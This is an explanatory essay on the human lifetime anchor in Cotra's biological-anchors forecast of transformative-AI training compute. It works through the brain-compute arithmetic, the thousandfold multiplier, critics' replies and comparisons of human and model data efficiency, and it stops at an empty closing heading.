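# The human lifetime anchor in Ajeya Cotra's forecast of AI training compute

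## What is the lifetime anchor, and where does 1e24 FLOP come from?

The human lifetime anchor is an estimate of how much computation it would take to train a very capable AI system. It is based on the idea that training an AI system with the abilities of a competent adult might take about as much computation as a human brain performs between infancy and adulthood, which is roughly 1e24 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). The anchor is one of several biological benchmarks in Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a long draft usually known as the Bio Anchors report. Ajeya Cotra wrote it at Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that funds work on the risks of advanced AI.

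"TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra defined this as a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth, so that an economy that now doubles every 25 years would double every two and a half. This definition doesn't specify the software, so to have something whose training compute she could estimate, Cotra pictured a single trained model, with many copies together bringing about the change. She thought a "virtual human" that could do a remote worker's job about as well and as cheaply as the worker would be enough, and that something a little less capable might be too.

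The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. FLOP measures total computation, and FLOP/s measures operations per second. The quantities are so large that people compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so three orders of magnitude is a factor of 1,000.

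Cotra asked how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms and network designs of 2020. The year matters because algorithms improve, so the same training takes fewer FLOP later. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls computation adjusted for this improvement "effective FLOPs"; "effective compute" means the same thing. According to Epoch AI's summary of her framework, Cotra used trends in algorithms, hardware prices and willingness to spend to estimate separately when someone could afford the required amount.

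### From running a brain to training one

Forecasters had compared computers with brains for decades before Cotra's report. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* includes a 1970 prediction by the statistician I. J. Good, who expected human-level AI in 1993, give or take a decade, based partly on the number of neurons in the brain. In 1978, the roboticist Hans Moravec projected that hardware equivalent to a human brain would be cheap within ten years.

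Moravec (1998) later worked through the comparison in *Power and Presence*. He estimated that the retina performs about a million detections of edges and motion, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or 1e9, instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 1e14 instructions per second for the whole brain. Extending the price trend of computers then gives a date when a machine that fast becomes affordable. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls doing this with an earlier, lower brain estimate of 1e13 operations per second and finding that a $10,000 computer would reach it by about 2020 or 2030.

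A computer as fast as a brain still needs the right program, as Moravec recognised. In machine learning, training produces that program. The computer runs a neural network on many examples and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Training takes far more computation than a single use of the finished network. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 1e10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. Cotra thought the older forecasts had expected human-level AI too soon because they underestimated the computation needed to find the right program, which is the quantity her report estimates.

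### Six hypotheses about the cost of training

There is no single biological answer to how much computation it took to "train" a human brain, and Cotra considered six hypotheses. She gave each a weight, her probability that the true requirement is roughly where that hypothesis places it, and reserved 10 percent for the possibility that all six are too low.

| Hypothesis | What sets the amount of computation | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
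|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain, from infancy to about age 32 | 1e27 | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | A model of roughly brain size, with feedback within seconds or minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | A model of roughly brain size, with feedback after hours or days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | A model of roughly brain size, with feedback after months or years | 1e38 | 15% |
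| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | – | 10% |

The medians are the ones Cotra reached before she discounted amounts of computation that companies could already afford. They span fourteen orders of magnitude, and almost two thirds of the weight sits on the three neural network hypotheses. Those use a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

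F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, which is the amount of experience a human would have in one second, however fast the computer runs. A person reads three or four words a second, so for a language model one subjective second is three or four words of text. Cotra's central value for F is 1e16 FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain. H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience the model needs to get one useful learning signal. It is short for a model that predicts the next word and gets immediate feedback, and much longer for one whose only feedback is whether it won a ten-minute game of StarCraft. The last term is the number of these signals the model needs, which grows with the number of parameters, P, at a rate Cotra estimated from theory and existing models.

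The lifetime hypothesis takes total training compute directly from a human life instead of using the formula, so it doesn't assume how large the model is or how much data each parameter needs.

### The multiplication

Cotra supposes that an intelligent person needs about a billion seconds to get from infancy to peak productivity. A year has about 3.15e7 seconds, so that is a little under 32 years. For the brain's speed she uses 1e15 FLOP/s, and the total follows:

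1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

This product is the lifetime figure. The lifetime hypothesis in the table is a probability distribution that Cotra based on this figure but centred about a thousand times higher. A V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020, performs up to about 1e14 FLOP/s and would take more than 300 years to perform 1e24 FLOP. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, would take a month at its full speed of 4e17 FLOP/s.

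The calculation uses a single constant rate for the brain's computation, whether a person is asleep or awake, six months old or thirty years old. Cotra considered counting from conception instead of birth and found that it made no material difference. Nearly all the uncertainty in the 1e24 figure comes from the estimate that the brain performs 1e15 FLOP per second.

### Where the brain estimate comes from

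That number comes from Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy with a background in philosophy. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods, giving most weight to the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the signals that brain cells send one another. Carlsmith (2020) summarises the arithmetic in *How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*. The brain has about 1e11 neurons, joined by 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the connections across which one neuron influences the next. Each neuron fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second, so between 1e13 and 1e15 signals cross synapses every second. A simple model of a signal's effect on the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the simple model misses something, which gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Computing when each neuron fires takes 100 to 1,000,000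 FLOP/s per neuron, which gives the same range for the whole brain.

Two things could make this estimate wrong. The brain also signals in other ways, including through chemicals that diffuse widely and cells other than neurons. Carlsmith's best guess is that these add little because they are mostly slower, less precise or less common. The estimate also has to cover learning. He thinks it plausibly does, but calls learning a significant source of uncertainty. That uncertainty matters more for the lifetime anchor than for his own purposes, because the anchor is meant to estimate the compute used in learning.

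The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already approximate and scales up the computation to the whole brain, as Moravec did with the retina. More recent neural networks that predict the output of the retina's cells need far more computation than Moravec's edge detectors, and scaling them up gives 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith also tried the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. An image classifier processing ten pictures a second uses about 1e10 FLOP/s. If full human performance would take 100 times that and the task occupies 1 percent of the visual cortex, the whole brain would need 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s. He calls his inputs for those two steps "very made-up", so how well the answer fits is weak evidence.

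The limit method uses physics to estimate an upper bound. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and an ideal computer operating at that minimum on the brain's 20 watts could perform about 7e21 ordinary FLOP/s. The brain might exceed this bound by computing in ways that erase fewer bits, but several of the experts were confident that the true requirement is far lower. The communication method, which Carlsmith only sketches, measures how fast the brain moves information and estimates its computing power from how much usually accompanies that rate in man-made machines. One such comparison suggests 1e14 FLOP/s or less, and another suggests 1e16 to 3e17.

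Carlsmith concludes that, given the right software, 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is needed. He warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates. The state of neuroscience is another reason for caution. Scientists have had a wiring map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, they had not built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

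Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s is an estimate of how much computation would be enough to match the brain. Nobody has measured this figure in a brain, and it doesn't depend on the brain performing anything like a FLOP. Carlsmith compares the problem to working out how many bricks a bridge needs when the only bridge in sight is made of steel. You can work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough to replace the steel, but that doesn't tell you the smallest number that would be enough, and it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge "really" contains. Similarly, 1e24 FLOP is a budget that would probably let a computer do what a brain does for 32 years, if somebody had the program.

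### How far the figure can move

Multiplying Carlsmith's mechanistic range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s by a billion seconds gives 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP. The lifetime figure of 1e24 FLOP is in the middle of this range, which spans four orders of magnitude and doesn't include any uncertainty about the comparison between children and AI models. The less likely 1e21 FLOP/s would raise the total to 1e30 FLOP, close to the median of Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis.

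The choice of age matters much less by comparison. Eighteen years is about 5.7e8 seconds, so stopping at 18 gives 5.7e23 FLOP, less than a factor of two below 1e24. Even stopping at five, when a child can talk and reason but is too young for most adult work, gives 1.6e23 FLOP, still within an order of magnitude of 1e24. Changing the lifetime estimate by much more would require a different figure for the brain's speed or a different view of what the sum should include.

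### What the figure leaves out

The largest omission is evolution, because the calculation starts at birth, when the brain is already set up to learn. In the lifetime anchor's scenario, Cotra told Filan, researchers can "write down the baby's development algorithm" and leave the model to learn the rest. Her evolution hypothesis adds the computation needed to find that algorithm by natural selection. She multiplies about 1e16 seconds since the first neurons by about 1e25 FLOP/s for all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment, most of them no bigger than a worm's. The result is 1e41 FLOP, seventeen orders of magnitude above the lifetime figure.

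Carlsmith also leaves out the body, counting only the brain's share of tasks that need limbs or information processing outside the brain. A child can practise in the physical world, but an AI model that learned by acting in a simulated world would need additional compute to run the simulation. Cotra expects the simulation to take much less compute than running the model itself.

The 1e24 FLOP also covers only one brain's computation. By age 32, a person has learned from parents, teachers and books, and so from thinking that other people did over many generations, which the estimate leaves out. This is probably the least damaging gap for a comparison with AI, since a model trained on human writing also learns from that thinking. But the text doesn't give the model a newborn's way of learning, so researchers would have to supply that themselves or make up for it with more data and computation.

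## Why did Cotra raise the figure a thousandfold and still give it 5 percent?

A budget of 1e24 FLOP would be enough to train an AI model that learned as well as a child does, but Cotra thought the models of 2020 learned much less well. In her neural network hypotheses, she had already assumed that a model would need ten times the brain's computation per subjective second. She argued that a factor of ten was too small for the lifetime hypothesis and settled on a thousand.

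### Four reasons for a larger figure

Her first reason was that AI models need far more data than people do. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its largest language model in 2020, on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes, and GPT-3 was nowhere near transformative.

The second reason concerns the size of the model. In the formula for the neural network hypotheses, a larger model needs more compute for each second of experience and more seconds of experience. The amount of data grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, so making a model ten times larger multiplies the training compute by 10 × 10^0.8, or about 63, which Cotra rounds to two orders of magnitude. This reason relies on a formula that the lifetime hypothesis doesn't otherwise use. It will not persuade someone who thinks a model could learn the way a brain does, since such a model might not follow the formula.

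Third, human-made devices are usually less efficient than their biological counterparts. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Cotra, had compared the two, and by her account the devices tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run and 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. She thought the brain's FLOP/s resembled the energy needed to run a device and a lifetime's computation resembled the energy needed to manufacture one, so the lifetime figure needed the larger correction.

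Finally, evolution may have given babies some knowledge at birth, such as a rough idea of what a face looks like, how languages work or where one object ends and another begins. Researchers might find a way to build the same knowledge into a model, but they would probably still use some computation on trial and error or on training the model to catch up.

None of this implies a multiplier of exactly 1,000, which Cotra says she chose "somewhat arbitrarily". An earlier version of her model used the lifetime figure with no multiplier. With the multiplier, the median budget is 1e27 FLOP. A model that performs 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times as much as the brain, could run on that budget for 1e11 subjective seconds, or 100 lifetimes. That is about as much experience as GPT-3 had.

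To get the full distribution around that median, Cotra multiplied her range of estimates for the brain's computing speed by 1e9 seconds, and then by a second uncertain factor with a median of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude. On a log scale, the result is roughly a bell curve with a longer tail toward larger amounts of computation. It gives a 50 percent chance that 1,000 times a brain's lifetime computation is enough. Both the original 1e24 FLOP and the short-horizon hypothesis's median of 1e31 FLOP lie within one standard deviation of the median.

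### Does the increase count the same inefficiency twice?

Steven Byrnes, who writes about brain-like AI, thought part of the increase was a mistake. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), he argued that Carlsmith's estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s had already allowed for the inefficiency of human technology when it translated neurons and synapses into computer arithmetic, so adding more orders of magnitude because artifacts are worse than organs would count that inefficiency twice.

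Byrnes illustrated this with energy use. If a computer performs 5e9 FLOP per joule, running at 1e15 FLOP/s takes 200 kilowatts. A brain uses about 20 watts, so the computer is already 10,000 times less efficient. Someone who multiplied its power use by another 1,000 because artifacts are generally less efficient than organs would get 200 megawatts for a job that takes 200 kilowatts. A reader replied that the 200-kilowatt estimate was about three orders of magnitude too high, because an A100 graphics processor performs more than 1e15 low-precision operations per second on 250 watts. Byrnes had taken his figure from a list of supercomputers, and he agreed that the graphics processor was the better guide. The correction removes most of the gap between computer and brain, but adding the penalty a second time would still be wrong.

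Byrnes's own guess was that the multiplier should be well below one. A laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds, but it takes far longer if it does so by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Likewise, one line of code that computes a sine could replace a ring of 30 neurons that sends a wave of activity round and round. If imitating the neurons takes 1e15 FLOP/s, a programmer who understood what the neurons were doing could get the same result with less. The reduction may be smaller than in the calculator example, though, because Carlsmith's figure already leaves out most of the biological detail.

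The charge of double counting holds if engineers end up running the brain's own learning algorithm. Byrnes assumes they will, in which case a model needs no more experience than a person and only the hardware differs. But Cotra was estimating how much compute training would take with the algorithms of 2020. Carlsmith assumed the right software, so his number includes no allowance for software that learns badly, and adding a penalty for that isn't double counting.

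Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* (2026) quotes a later objection to the comparison with artifacts, from a reader named David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had estimated that AI was about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one, drawing on cases such as dialysis machines and kidneys, solar panels and leaves, and the energy efficiency of a V100 chip. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these cases had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, and would have produced a very similar estimate 20 years earlier or later. He was not discussing the lifetime multiplier, but her third reason for it uses the same kind of comparison and has the same weakness. The data gap remains the best support for the thousandfold increase, because GPT-3's training data is evidence of how well a neural network learned in 2020.

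### Two ways the hypothesis could be true

Cotra found it hard to see how even the increased figure of 1e27 FLOP would be enough. By her formula, a model with 1e15 parameters that performs 1e16 FLOP per subjective second would need orders of magnitude more training compute, even if it got useful feedback in less than a second. She could think of two ways 1e27 FLOP might still be enough.

One possibility was a much smaller model, performing perhaps 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP per subjective second and learning from tasks that give feedback every 1 to 10 seconds. If a model with 1e12 parameters ran at 1e12 FLOP per second and needed one second-long example per parameter, training would take roughly 1e24 FLOP. But such a model would perform at least a thousand times less computation per second than the brain, and Cotra saw no reason to expect human designs to beat natural selection by so much. She also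 doubted that training on such short tasks would be enough. Transformative work might need abilities that evolution shaped over whole lifetimes, such as learning new skills quickly, and the known ideas for teaching these with short tasks might fail.

The other way was for researchers to find a model of roughly brain size that learned about as efficiently as a baby. They would have to do this within two to five years of effort, perhaps by building in a baby's intuitions about physics and other people. Existing models showed no sign of such efficiency. Cotra knew of no plausible way to improve their sample efficiency dramatically and quickly, and she saw no reason why the tasks that matter most should need fewer examples than those researchers had already tried.

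Both doubts depend on extrapolating from the neural networks of 2020. Byrnes rejected that extrapolation because he supposed that the brain uses a fundamentally different kind of learning algorithm, for which nobody has measured how data requirements grow with size.

### The missing product

Cotra's other main objection was economic. The training run that used the most compute in 2019 was for AlphaStar, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays the video game StarCraft. It used about 1e23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. Even with its median at 1e27 FLOP, the lifetime hypothesis implied a substantial probability that a run no larger than AlphaStar's could have produced a transformative model, and a large probability that $30 million to $1 billion would have been enough. Many companies could afford that, but none had built such a model.

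Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) applies the same reasoning to the raw figure of 1e24 FLOP. Training GPT-3 took only slightly less than that, so if 1e24 FLOP were enough, OpenAI should have reached human-level AI by accident while working on the next version.

Cotra also thought the hypothesis conflicted with the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors can know. If transformative AI were so cheap, investors would have drastically underpriced AI companies and everything those companies buy. The world economy would also have to go from about 3 percent annual growth to about 30 percent without passing through the rates in between. Cotra didn't think that markets were always efficient or that technology always advanced smoothly, but she expected AI to be earning far more by 2020 if it were this close.

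Cotra applied this argument by reducing the probability at the low end of every hypothesis's distribution. She set the probability to zero below 1e23 FLOP and left it unchanged above 1e27. Between those points, the share she kept rose by a quarter with each order of magnitude, from a quarter at 1e24 to three quarters at 1e26. The unadjusted lifetime figure therefore keeps about a quarter of its original probability. The cut removed about 30 percent of the lifetime distribution and 10 percent of the short-horizon one, and less than 5 percent of each of the others.

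This explains why summaries of the report disagree about the median. The original median was 1e27 FLOP. The cut removed 30 percent of the distribution, all from below that point, so the half above it became 50/70, or 71 percent, of what was left, and the median rose to about 1e28. Cotra starts from 1e28 when she projects how the requirement falls after 2020. Epoch AI gives both figures without explaining why they differ, and it presents 1e27 as the direct result of multiplying out the brain's computation, which leaves out the thousandfold increase.

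The market argument explains only part of the low weight. Cotra calls it "almost a factor of ~2" against the hypothesis, but removing 30 percent of the probability reduces it by a factor of only about 1.4. Without the argument, the weight would be between 7 and 10 percent instead of 5. The rest of her scepticism comes from what she knew about machine learning, especially that models need many more examples than people do to learn a comparable task reliably.

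*Biological Anchors*, which works through Cotra's report, raises the weight on the lifetime hypothesis from 5 to 20 percent and cuts the genome hypothesis to zero. It also changes her assumptions about economic growth, spending, chip prices and algorithms. Together, these changes move the median date for transformative AI from 2052 to about 2065. Lower spending and slower declines in chip prices make the date later, while more weight on the lifetime hypothesis makes it earlier, so this test doesn't isolate how much the 5 percent matters.

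### An algorithm nobody has found

Byrnes replied to the market argument that "people can't use an algorithm that doesn't yet exist." Companies with a billion dollars to spend in 2020 could buy chips, but if the brain's method of learning was still unknown, their failure to build transformative AI was not evidence of how much computation that method needs.

His essay develops this from four assumptions, which he says he doesn't exactly believe: that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm, that the algorithm is fundamentally different from deep neural networks, that people could understand it but don't yet, and that someone will eventually work it out. He then thought it plausible, meaning a probability above about 25 percent, that mature systems that could be trained all the way to transformative AI would follow in under ten years. The field took about seven years to get from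 AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the deep learning boom, to the billion-parameter language model GPT-2, and much of the equipment and expertise would carry over. A run of 1e24 FLOP would take 140 days at AlphaStar's pace, and he thought training might cost less than $10 million.

One reader objected that Byrnes's conclusion depended entirely on his assumptions and asked why anyone should accept them. Byrnes replied that he was arguing only for what would follow if they were true.

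Byrnes and Cotra disagree less than they seem to. Her 5 percent is about the algorithms of 2020, including what researchers could design with a few years of effort, and the market argument is fair evidence about those. Byrnes was describing the effect of a later discovery. Cotra did assume the requirement would fall as algorithms improved, but for the lifetime hypothesis she had it halve every three and a half years and fall by at most a factor of 100 by 2100. A sudden discovery of the brain's algorithm would break that schedule. The remaining dispute is about how likely such a discovery is, and a company's spending in 2020 can't settle that.

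### Birds and planes

Byrnes's case for the lifetime figure depended on a new algorithm, but Daniel Kokotajlo thought, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), that existing methods might be enough. He proposed a "human-brain-human-lifetime" milestone, the point at which developers have enough computation to train a neural network as large as the human brain for as long as a human lifetime. He suggested that working out the remaining details might then take only a few years, though he deliberately didn't specify exactly how to measure size and training time.

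Kokotajlo drew an analogy with the history of flight. In the late 1800s nobody understood how birds soared without flapping or how they kept their balance, and a sceptic could have listed many such mysteries. Kokotajlo guessed that the key factor was how much power an engine produced for its weight. He had a research assistant collect data on historical engines, and found that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle on that measure. He concluded that the Wright brothers flew first because of their insight and experiments, but that powered flight arrived in that decade because engines had become good enough.

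A sceptic about AI can point to the brain's efficiency in the same way, but Kokotajlo thought this was almost no evidence that transformative AI is hard. Evolution would have made the brain efficient even if a crude network ten times its size worked equally well, because a brain that large would use ten times the energy and be hard to give birth to. Evolution also couldn't supply ten times the training data, since a longer childhood gives an animal more chances to be eaten. Engineers don't face these limits, so if a design fails, they can try again with ten times the parameters and training, and each increase makes a working design easier to find.

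According to Kokotajlo, poor sample efficiency, Cotra's main reason for doubt, is a serious objection only if transformative AI needs good sample efficiency and researchers won't achieve it soon after they have enough computation. He sketched an argument for both claims. First, an AI that learned to run a company as slowly as current models learn would make expensive mistakes, and its skills would be out of date by the time it acquired them. Second, researchers had already worked on the problem for decades, and larger networks were improving too gradually to catch up with people. He called this a good argument but did not yet accept it, partly because he hadn't checked its claims and suspected that some were false.

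Flight is a single case, and Kokotajlo described it as weak evidence. He wanted someone to examine other inventions with a biological model to see whether flight was typical. His milestone is also compatible with Cotra's multiplier and a requirement of 1e27 FLOP, because he asks sceptics to show that an obstacle would remain after developers had passed the milestone by several orders of magnitude. He and Cotra disagree mainly about whether developers would need a new way to learn from less data or could use more computation instead.

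### Can any biological anchor give a date?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who researches and writes about the dangers of AI, objected to the whole method in a 2021 dialogue with an imaginary spokesman for Open Philanthropy. He argued that Moravec's old forecasts had failed because nobody knew what result a given amount of computation would produce, and that Cotra didn't know either. Even if she was right about the biology, he said, the first successful AI might use a design that her figures didn't apply to. He suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond the level of GPT-3.

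*Biological Anchors* illustrates the worry with a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space. The moon travels through space, so he measures it and predicts that spaceflight will arrive when ships are as large as the moon. Ships were getting larger, but spaceflight didn't depend on their size.

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that Cotra's forecast estimates when one very expensive route to transformative AI will become affordable, and doesn't depend on deep learning being the method that succeeds. If that route would work, then by that date somebody will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one, so the estimate is a soft upper bound on how long transformative AI will take. The disagreement rests on whether the expensive route would work. Yudkowsky had anticipated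 Karnofsky's reply and said that it probably wouldn't work at all. Karnofsky thought that something not too far from the GPT design probably would, given enough computation and decades of further research.

Yudkowsky also invoked Platt's Law, a half-joking rule that every forecast puts human-level AI 30 years away. Cotra's 2020 report had a median of about 2050. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts don't fit the rule very closely, and that people using the same report had reached very different dates. His own median was 40 years away, while several people he knew had medians of 15 years or less. He also defended Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level AI between 2010 and 2020, which he thought looked much better than the common assumption that human-level AI was nowhere close.

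Karnofsky's defence gives little support to the lifetime hypothesis in particular. An upper bound has to be an amount of compute that would very likely be enough, and the lifetime hypothesis's median of 1e27 FLOP is the lowest of Cotra's six. Yudkowsky thought it possible that AI would need much less computation than a brain, because he put the brain's software at under 1 percent of the theoretical maximum efficiency, but he didn't think anyone could turn this into a date. Karnofsky wouldn't bet that software 100 times as efficient as the brain's will arrive in the coming decades.

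When Astral Codex Ten reviewed the exchange in February 2026, no new paradigm had replaced deep learning. The closest candidate was letting a model compute for longer before it answers, a technique introduced around 2024, but the review didn't count that as the kind of break Yudkowsky had in mind. It did credit him with a second argument, that transformative AI would come before the 2050s either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because researchers had found something better by then. Quick progress with deep learning supports Karnofsky's premise that the compute-heavy route can work, and it also makes the lower end of Cotra's range more plausible than it looked in 2020.

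## How much more data do AI models need than a person, and why?

Cotra estimated that GPT-3 had read 100 lifetimes' worth of text, based on its 300 billion training tokens. A token is a unit of text, on average a little shorter than an English word. She put OpenAI Five, a program that plays the team game Dota 2, at 200 lifetimes, and AlphaStar at 10,000. These figures are rough. For example, AlphaStar's published training details imply about 13,300 years of play, or about 400 lifetimes of 32 years.

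Each of GPT-3's lifetimes is about 3 billion tokens of nonstop reading, much more language than a real person gets. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or 200 million tokens by adulthood. By that count, GPT-3 trained on 1,500 times as much language as a person gets. The cognitive scientist Michael Frank told Stanford Engineering that GPT-3 had seen 500 billion words and a 16-month-old perhaps 15 million. That is a ratio of about 33,000, but GPT-3 also knows a great deal that no toddler does.

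Training sets have grown since GPT-3. Patel estimates that today's leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is roughly 1e5 to 1e6 times an adult's 200 million.

### Counting the other senses

The ratio shrinks if we also count what children see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that this would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which leaves models with roughly 100 to 10,000 times as much.

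Counting data in bits can reverse the gap between models and people. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and recordings from guinea-pig retinas suggest that each fibre carries about 10 bits a second. Allowing for overlap between the two eyes' views, that is 1.2e7 bits a second, or 2.4e15 bits over the 2e8 seconds that a 12-year-old has spent awake. A large training set of 4e13 tokens, at about 4 bits per token, contains 1.6e14 bits. On this measure the child has received 15 times as much data as the model. Much of the child's data is repetitive, though, because a room looks nearly the same from one second to the next.

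Blind people's abilities are evidence about how much all this visual data matters. Byrnes thinks vision supplies more than 99 percent of the brain's sensory data, although he hadn't double-checked the figure. Yet he thinks people born blind, and deafblind people, are about as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense is directly relevant. In DeSmith's *New Insights Into Early Childhood Language Learning*, the language researcher Elika Bergelson describes blind adults' language skills as "largely indistinguishable" from sighted people's. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language.

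This is strong evidence that the volume of visual data doesn't explain human learning. It doesn't show that language alone is enough, because a blind child can still pick up a cup, drop it and find out what happens, while a text-only model has to learn this from what people have written about cups. Byrnes also points out that a fair count of training data would include the images and video that frontier models train on.

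### What evolution could have supplied

Perhaps evolution did some of the learning in advance. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possible values, so it holds about 750 megabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes assumes a whole byte for each pair.) The parameters of a frontier model take up terabytes, so the genome is too small to hold anything like a trained network. Patel thinks evolution instead found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, the measures of error that learning reduces.

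A small amount of inherited knowledge could still save a lot of data, and experiments with games show how much prior knowledge helps. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey and colleagues altered a simple platform game to hide the cues that people rely on, for example by replacing recognisable objects with plain blocks and filling empty space with textures that looked like ladders and platforms. When they masked the main object cues together, people took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2. They also tested a curiosity-driven learning program on a smaller game, and it did about as well without most of these cues because it had never used them.

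*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) describes the reverse experiment, in which researchers gave a program called EMPA human-like assumptions about objects, agents and how they interact. EMPA learned new games within minutes and closely matched human learning efficiency across 90 of them. But it works out each game's rules by Bayesian inference, so its success doesn't show that a deep neural network with the same assumptions would learn as fast.

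The people in these experiments had also spent years learning what things like ladders are for. Their speed may come from childhood as much as from evolution, and the 200 million tokens already include childhood. The experiments therefore cast more doubt on comparisons of single skills than on comparisons of whole lifetimes. For example, a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles, but the teenager starts with 16 years of experience with moving objects and other people.

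Byrnes agrees that this driving comparison is unfair and proposes a fairer one. An algorithm would get the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos to watch and books to read, followed by 30 hours of driving practice. He says no existing general-purpose algorithm would then drive as well as a person. Computer memory may well limit Tesla's cars. Their current hardware has 16 gigabytes, enough for about 32 billion parameters at most, over a thousand times fewer than the brain has synapses. But Byrnes doubts that any existing algorithm would pass his test even on a larger computer.

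### Would a bigger network need less data?

Larger networks generally need less data to reach the same level of skill. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel estimates that frontier models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, which is uncertain, the brain is about 20 times larger.

The Chinchilla scaling law, which researchers at DeepMind fitted in 2022, makes it possible to estimate how much that helps:

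L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that remains however large N and D become, and A, B, a and b are constants. Adding parameters shrinks the middle term but doesn't change the last one.

Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. For a fixed amount of compute, the loss is lowest when a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b, so at that point the parameter term is b/a times as large as the data term. Now suppose the number of parameters becomes infinite and the parameter term vanishes. The developer can reduce the data from D to a smaller amount, D′, until the data term alone makes up the difference:

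B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With the Chinchilla exponents, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, D/D′ is about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. Even infinitely many parameters would therefore cut the data requirement only by a factor of about 8 to 10. By the same equation, a network 20 times larger would cut it by a factor of about 4.5. Patel concludes that people must be on "a different scaling curve altogether."

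The result depends on starting from a compute-optimal model, which has about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers who want a model that is cheap to run often make it smaller and train it for longer, on as many as 2,000 tokens per parameter. Starting from 2,000, the equation allows a reduction of about 140 times, because the model is so small for its data. Even that would leave most of a gap of 1e5 unexplained. Patel's frontier model, with 5 trillion parameters and perhaps 100 trillion tokens, is close to the compute-optimal ratio.

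The extrapolation is long, and the law describes standard training, in which a model sees most of its data once. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how to train models when data is limited but compute is plentiful. They used 200 million tokens of web text, the same as Patel's figure for a person. With standard methods, repeating the text too often or enlarging the model too much made it worse at predicting new text. They fixed this by making weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, up to 30 times stronger than usual. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. They estimate that with unlimited compute, the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the combined method. They also gave an already trained model further training on mathematics. Averaging several models and repeating 4 billion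 tokens of data worked better than the usual single pass through 73 billion, a 17.5-fold reduction in data by their count.

The data gap matters to the lifetime anchor only through its effect on computation, and the brain partly offsets it by doing more computation per token. By age 18 a brain has performed about 5.7e23 FLOP, so if the person has encountered 2e8 tokens, the brain has used about 3e15 FLOP per token. This figure counts everything the brain did, including seeing and walking, as language processing. Training a model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or 3e13 FLOP per token for a model that uses 5 trillion parameters for each token. The model uses 100 times less computation per token, so a data gap of 1e5 to 1e6 times becomes a compute gap of 1,000 to 10,000 times. Cotra's thousandfold multiplier is at the bottom of that range.

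### Cheap text and expensive computation

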